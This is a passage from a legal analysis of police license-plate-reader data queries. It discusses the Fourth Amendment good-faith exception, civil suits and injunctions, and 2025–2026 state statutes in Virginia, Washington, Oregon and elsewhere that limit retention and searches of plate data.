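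*Leon* does not help an officer who never sought a warrant, and hardly any officers running historical queries have sought one. In those cases, the government has to rely on *Davis v. United States* (2011). Police in Alabama arrested Willie Davis, a passenger in a car, handcuffed him and put him in a patrol car. They then searched the car and found a gun in his jacket. Eleventh Circuit precedent allowed this at the time. While Davis's appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided in another case that such searches were generally unconstitutional. In *Davis*, the Court still refused to suppress the gun because the officers had followed binding precedent exactly.

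*Porter* may now give officers in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi the same protection, at least for alerts. In Ohio, the government could cite *Ellison*, the registration case. In most of the country, including Oklahoma, police have only *Knotts* and many nonbinding trial court rulings.

The government's case for relying on *Knotts* is stronger than it first appears, because several federal appeals courts accepted a similar argument after *Jones*. They admitted evidence from earlier warrantless GPS tracking on the ground that officers could reasonably have believed *Knotts* allowed it. The Fourth Circuit did so in *United States v. Stephens* (2014), as did the full Third Circuit in *United States v. Katzin* (2014). *Knotts* concerned a beeper, so prosecutors will probably argue that if officers could reasonably apply it to GPS trackers, they could also apply it to cameras.

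The best answer is that those officers attached their trackers before *Jones* and *Carpenter*. The Court in *Davis* also referred to precedent that "specifically authorizes a particular police practice," and *Knotts* doesn't specifically authorize dragnets.

Prosecutors can also argue more broadly that language in *Davis* suggests judges should suppress evidence only when police were at least grossly negligent or knew they were breaking the law. An officer who knew that nearly every judge had approved plate queries fits neither description. But Sotomayor wrote separately in *Davis* that the Court hadn't decided what should happen when the law is unsettled, and the Court hasn't decided that question since.

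Courts should not extend the good-faith exception to these queries. Officers who are unsure about the law can apply for a warrant, and if the judge issues one in error, *Leon* protects the evidence. If courts also excuse officers who don't apply, officers have no reason to do so. This argument is strongest for queries made since *Chatrie*, which gave every department reason to question whether its searches were legal. For a query made in 2023, a judge could reasonably admit or exclude the evidence.

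### What a lawsuit can do instead

Suppressing evidence doesn't help a driver whose ex-boyfriend on the police force reads her travel history. She can sue for damages under a federal civil rights statute, but officers are immune unless they violated clearly established law. Because the law on plate queries is unsettled, this immunity tends to protect officers in civil cases, and their evidence may be admitted in criminal cases for the same reason. Cities don't have that immunity, but to hold one liable she would have to show that its own policy or custom caused the violation, which is difficult if department rules banned personal searches.

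An injunction is a court order about future conduct, so the officers' past good faith doesn't matter, and it can protect people before anyone looks them up. Schmidt and Arrington want such an order in Norfolk.

Injunctions are also hard to get. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Court held that a man whom police had choked couldn't get an order against chokeholds because he couldn't show that they were likely to choke him again. Most drivers similarly couldn't show that police are likely to query their data, which is why the Norfolk suit challenges only the photographing and storage. A judge must also weigh the harm an injunction would do to the public, and Norfolk would point to the stolen cars and missing people that its cameras help find.

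Even if the two drivers win, the order might protect only them. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Court held that federal judges generally can't give a plaintiff more relief than that plaintiff needs. Norfolk could propose deleting only the two drivers' sightings as soon as the cameras record them. The drivers would reply that this wouldn't fully protect them, since they also drive borrowed cars and buy new ones. A class action on behalf of all Norfolk drivers would avoid the problem.

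### The rules that states have written

Virginia drivers already have some of the protection that Schmidt and Arrington are asking for. Since July 2025, the Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* has allowed police to search plate data only when investigating a crime under Virginia law or a local ordinance, looking for missing or endangered people, or working on human trafficking cases. Officers have to enter the purpose, the offense type and a case number or call for service. Willful misuse is a crime, so a Virginia sheriff who tracked his wife could be charged, whereas the Idaho sheriff who did so was not.

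For a criminal investigation, the statute requires reasonable suspicion "that a crime was committed," not a warrant or suspicion of a particular driver. Alaniz's query in Tulsa would have broken this rule because he wasn't investigating any crime. But a Norfolk detective investigating a real burglary could look up the pickup on a hunch that it was involved.

The statute's rule on evidence is stronger than the Fourth Amendment's in one way, because its text contains no good-faith exception. If police search for a forbidden purpose, share data illegally, or stop a car without checking an alert, state prosecutors can't use what they find. An officer who typed "la la la la" as the reason for a search today could lose the case. But the rule binds only the Commonwealth, so federal prosecutors in Norfolk could probably still use the evidence. The rule also doesn't cover the 21-day limit on keeping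 data. A department that keeps sightings for two months breaks the law, but that violation alone doesn't keep the sightings out of court.

This gap matters because departments have done that. According to Carscoops, the Virginia State Crime Commission found that 33 departments had kept data for more than 21 days and that some had shared it illegally. Nearly a third of the state's 361 agencies hadn't answered the commission's mandatory survey, so the real number could be higher. The commission published its report in January 2026, six months after the law took effect, and compliance may have improved since.

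Washington had no plate-reader law until the end of March 2026. The new law took effect immediately, according to OPB's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026). *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) defines "agency" to include every state and local body. The Association of Washington Cities (2026) explains that the law limits data retention to 21 days, keeps illegally gathered data out of court and lets people sue. The grounds for keeping data longer include a felony or gross misdemeanor warrant.

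During the debate over Washington's Senate Bill 6002, Tee Sannon of the ACLU of Washington told The Urbanist that the bill would require a felony warrant to search "old" plate data. The enacted law requires a probable-cause warrant for data collected by private parties such as shops, according to MRSC, a nonprofit that advises the state's local governments. No federal court has gone that far. But Flock Safety argues in *What Does Washington Senate Bill 6002 Mean for ALPR Use in Washington* that private owners may still be able to volunteer their data. If so, police would need a warrant only when the owner refused.

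Oregon's 2026 law responds mainly to the sharing of plate data. OPB's *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (2026) reports Senator Floyd Prozanski's warning that outsiders, including federal agencies and other states, could get the data "for purposes that are not lawful within the state." New Hampshire's older, simpler law requires police to delete most plate records within three minutes unless they match a wanted vehicle, so a historical query there would have almost nothing to search.

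Colorado considered a bill, SB26-070, that would have generally required a warrant for historical plate data. Its sponsors announced on April 29, 2026, that it wouldn't move forward that year, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), which had supported it.

### The other Oklahoma ruling

In September 2024, two years before *Kyle*, a court in McClain County, Oklahoma, threw out plate-reader evidence in *State v. Ifabiyi* because it found that state law prohibited the police from using the technology that way. It did not decide whether the query was a Fourth Amendment search. This account comes from *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024), an Oklahoma House of Representatives press release from Representative Tom Gann, who opposes the cameras. Lawmakers had rejected two bills that year to authorize them.

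A defendant who wins this way avoids every problem with *Knotts*, mosaics and thresholds, because the court only has to read the statute. But the legislature can repeal the protection, and one county judge's reading doesn't bind the rest of the state. KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmaker warns against AI license plate tech helping criminals* (2024) reported that Gann predicted the ruling would be the first of many and led a legislative study the next month to help him draft a ban. Tulsa County deputies were still running Flock queries in May 2026. Kyle couldn't have relied on the state ruling alone, because federal courts generally admit evidence that police obtained in violation of state law.

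### Should legislatures set the rules?

Alito argued in *Jones* that legislatures are better placed than courts to write detailed rules for new technology. The state laws support his view, since no judge could find a 21-day limit, a monthly audit or a criminal penalty for stalking in the words of the Fourth Amendment. Legislatures can also regulate the cameras of homeowners associations and shops, which the Constitution may not cover, and they can change an ineffective rule without waiting years for the right case.

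State legislatures have been slow to regulate plate readers, and their laws vary widely. When Washington's bill reached the governor, at least 23 other states had regulated the devices since 2007, according to Government Technology, which leaves about half the states without such a law. New Hampshire police must delete most records after three minutes, while Georgia police can keep them for 30 months. Drivers cross state lines, often without knowing that the rules have changed, and they can't vote for legislators in the states they pass through.

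A statute with weak protections might also make it harder to exclude unconstitutionally obtained evidence than if there were no statute. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the Supreme Court extended the good-faith exception to officers who reasonably rely on a statute that a court later strikes down. If the Fourth Circuit later required a warrant, a Virginia officer who had searched without one but followed the 2025 law could argue that this exception applies.

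A constitutional ruling would leave more room for legislation than the 16 states suggested when they warned that it would cut lawmaking short. In 1967 the Supreme Court struck down New York's eavesdropping statute and then decided *Katz*. Congress passed the federal wiretap law the following year, with rules on which crimes justify a wiretap, how long it may last and when police have to tell the people they recorded. If a court required warrants for historical queries, legislatures would have similar questions to settle, starting with how long anyone may keep the data.
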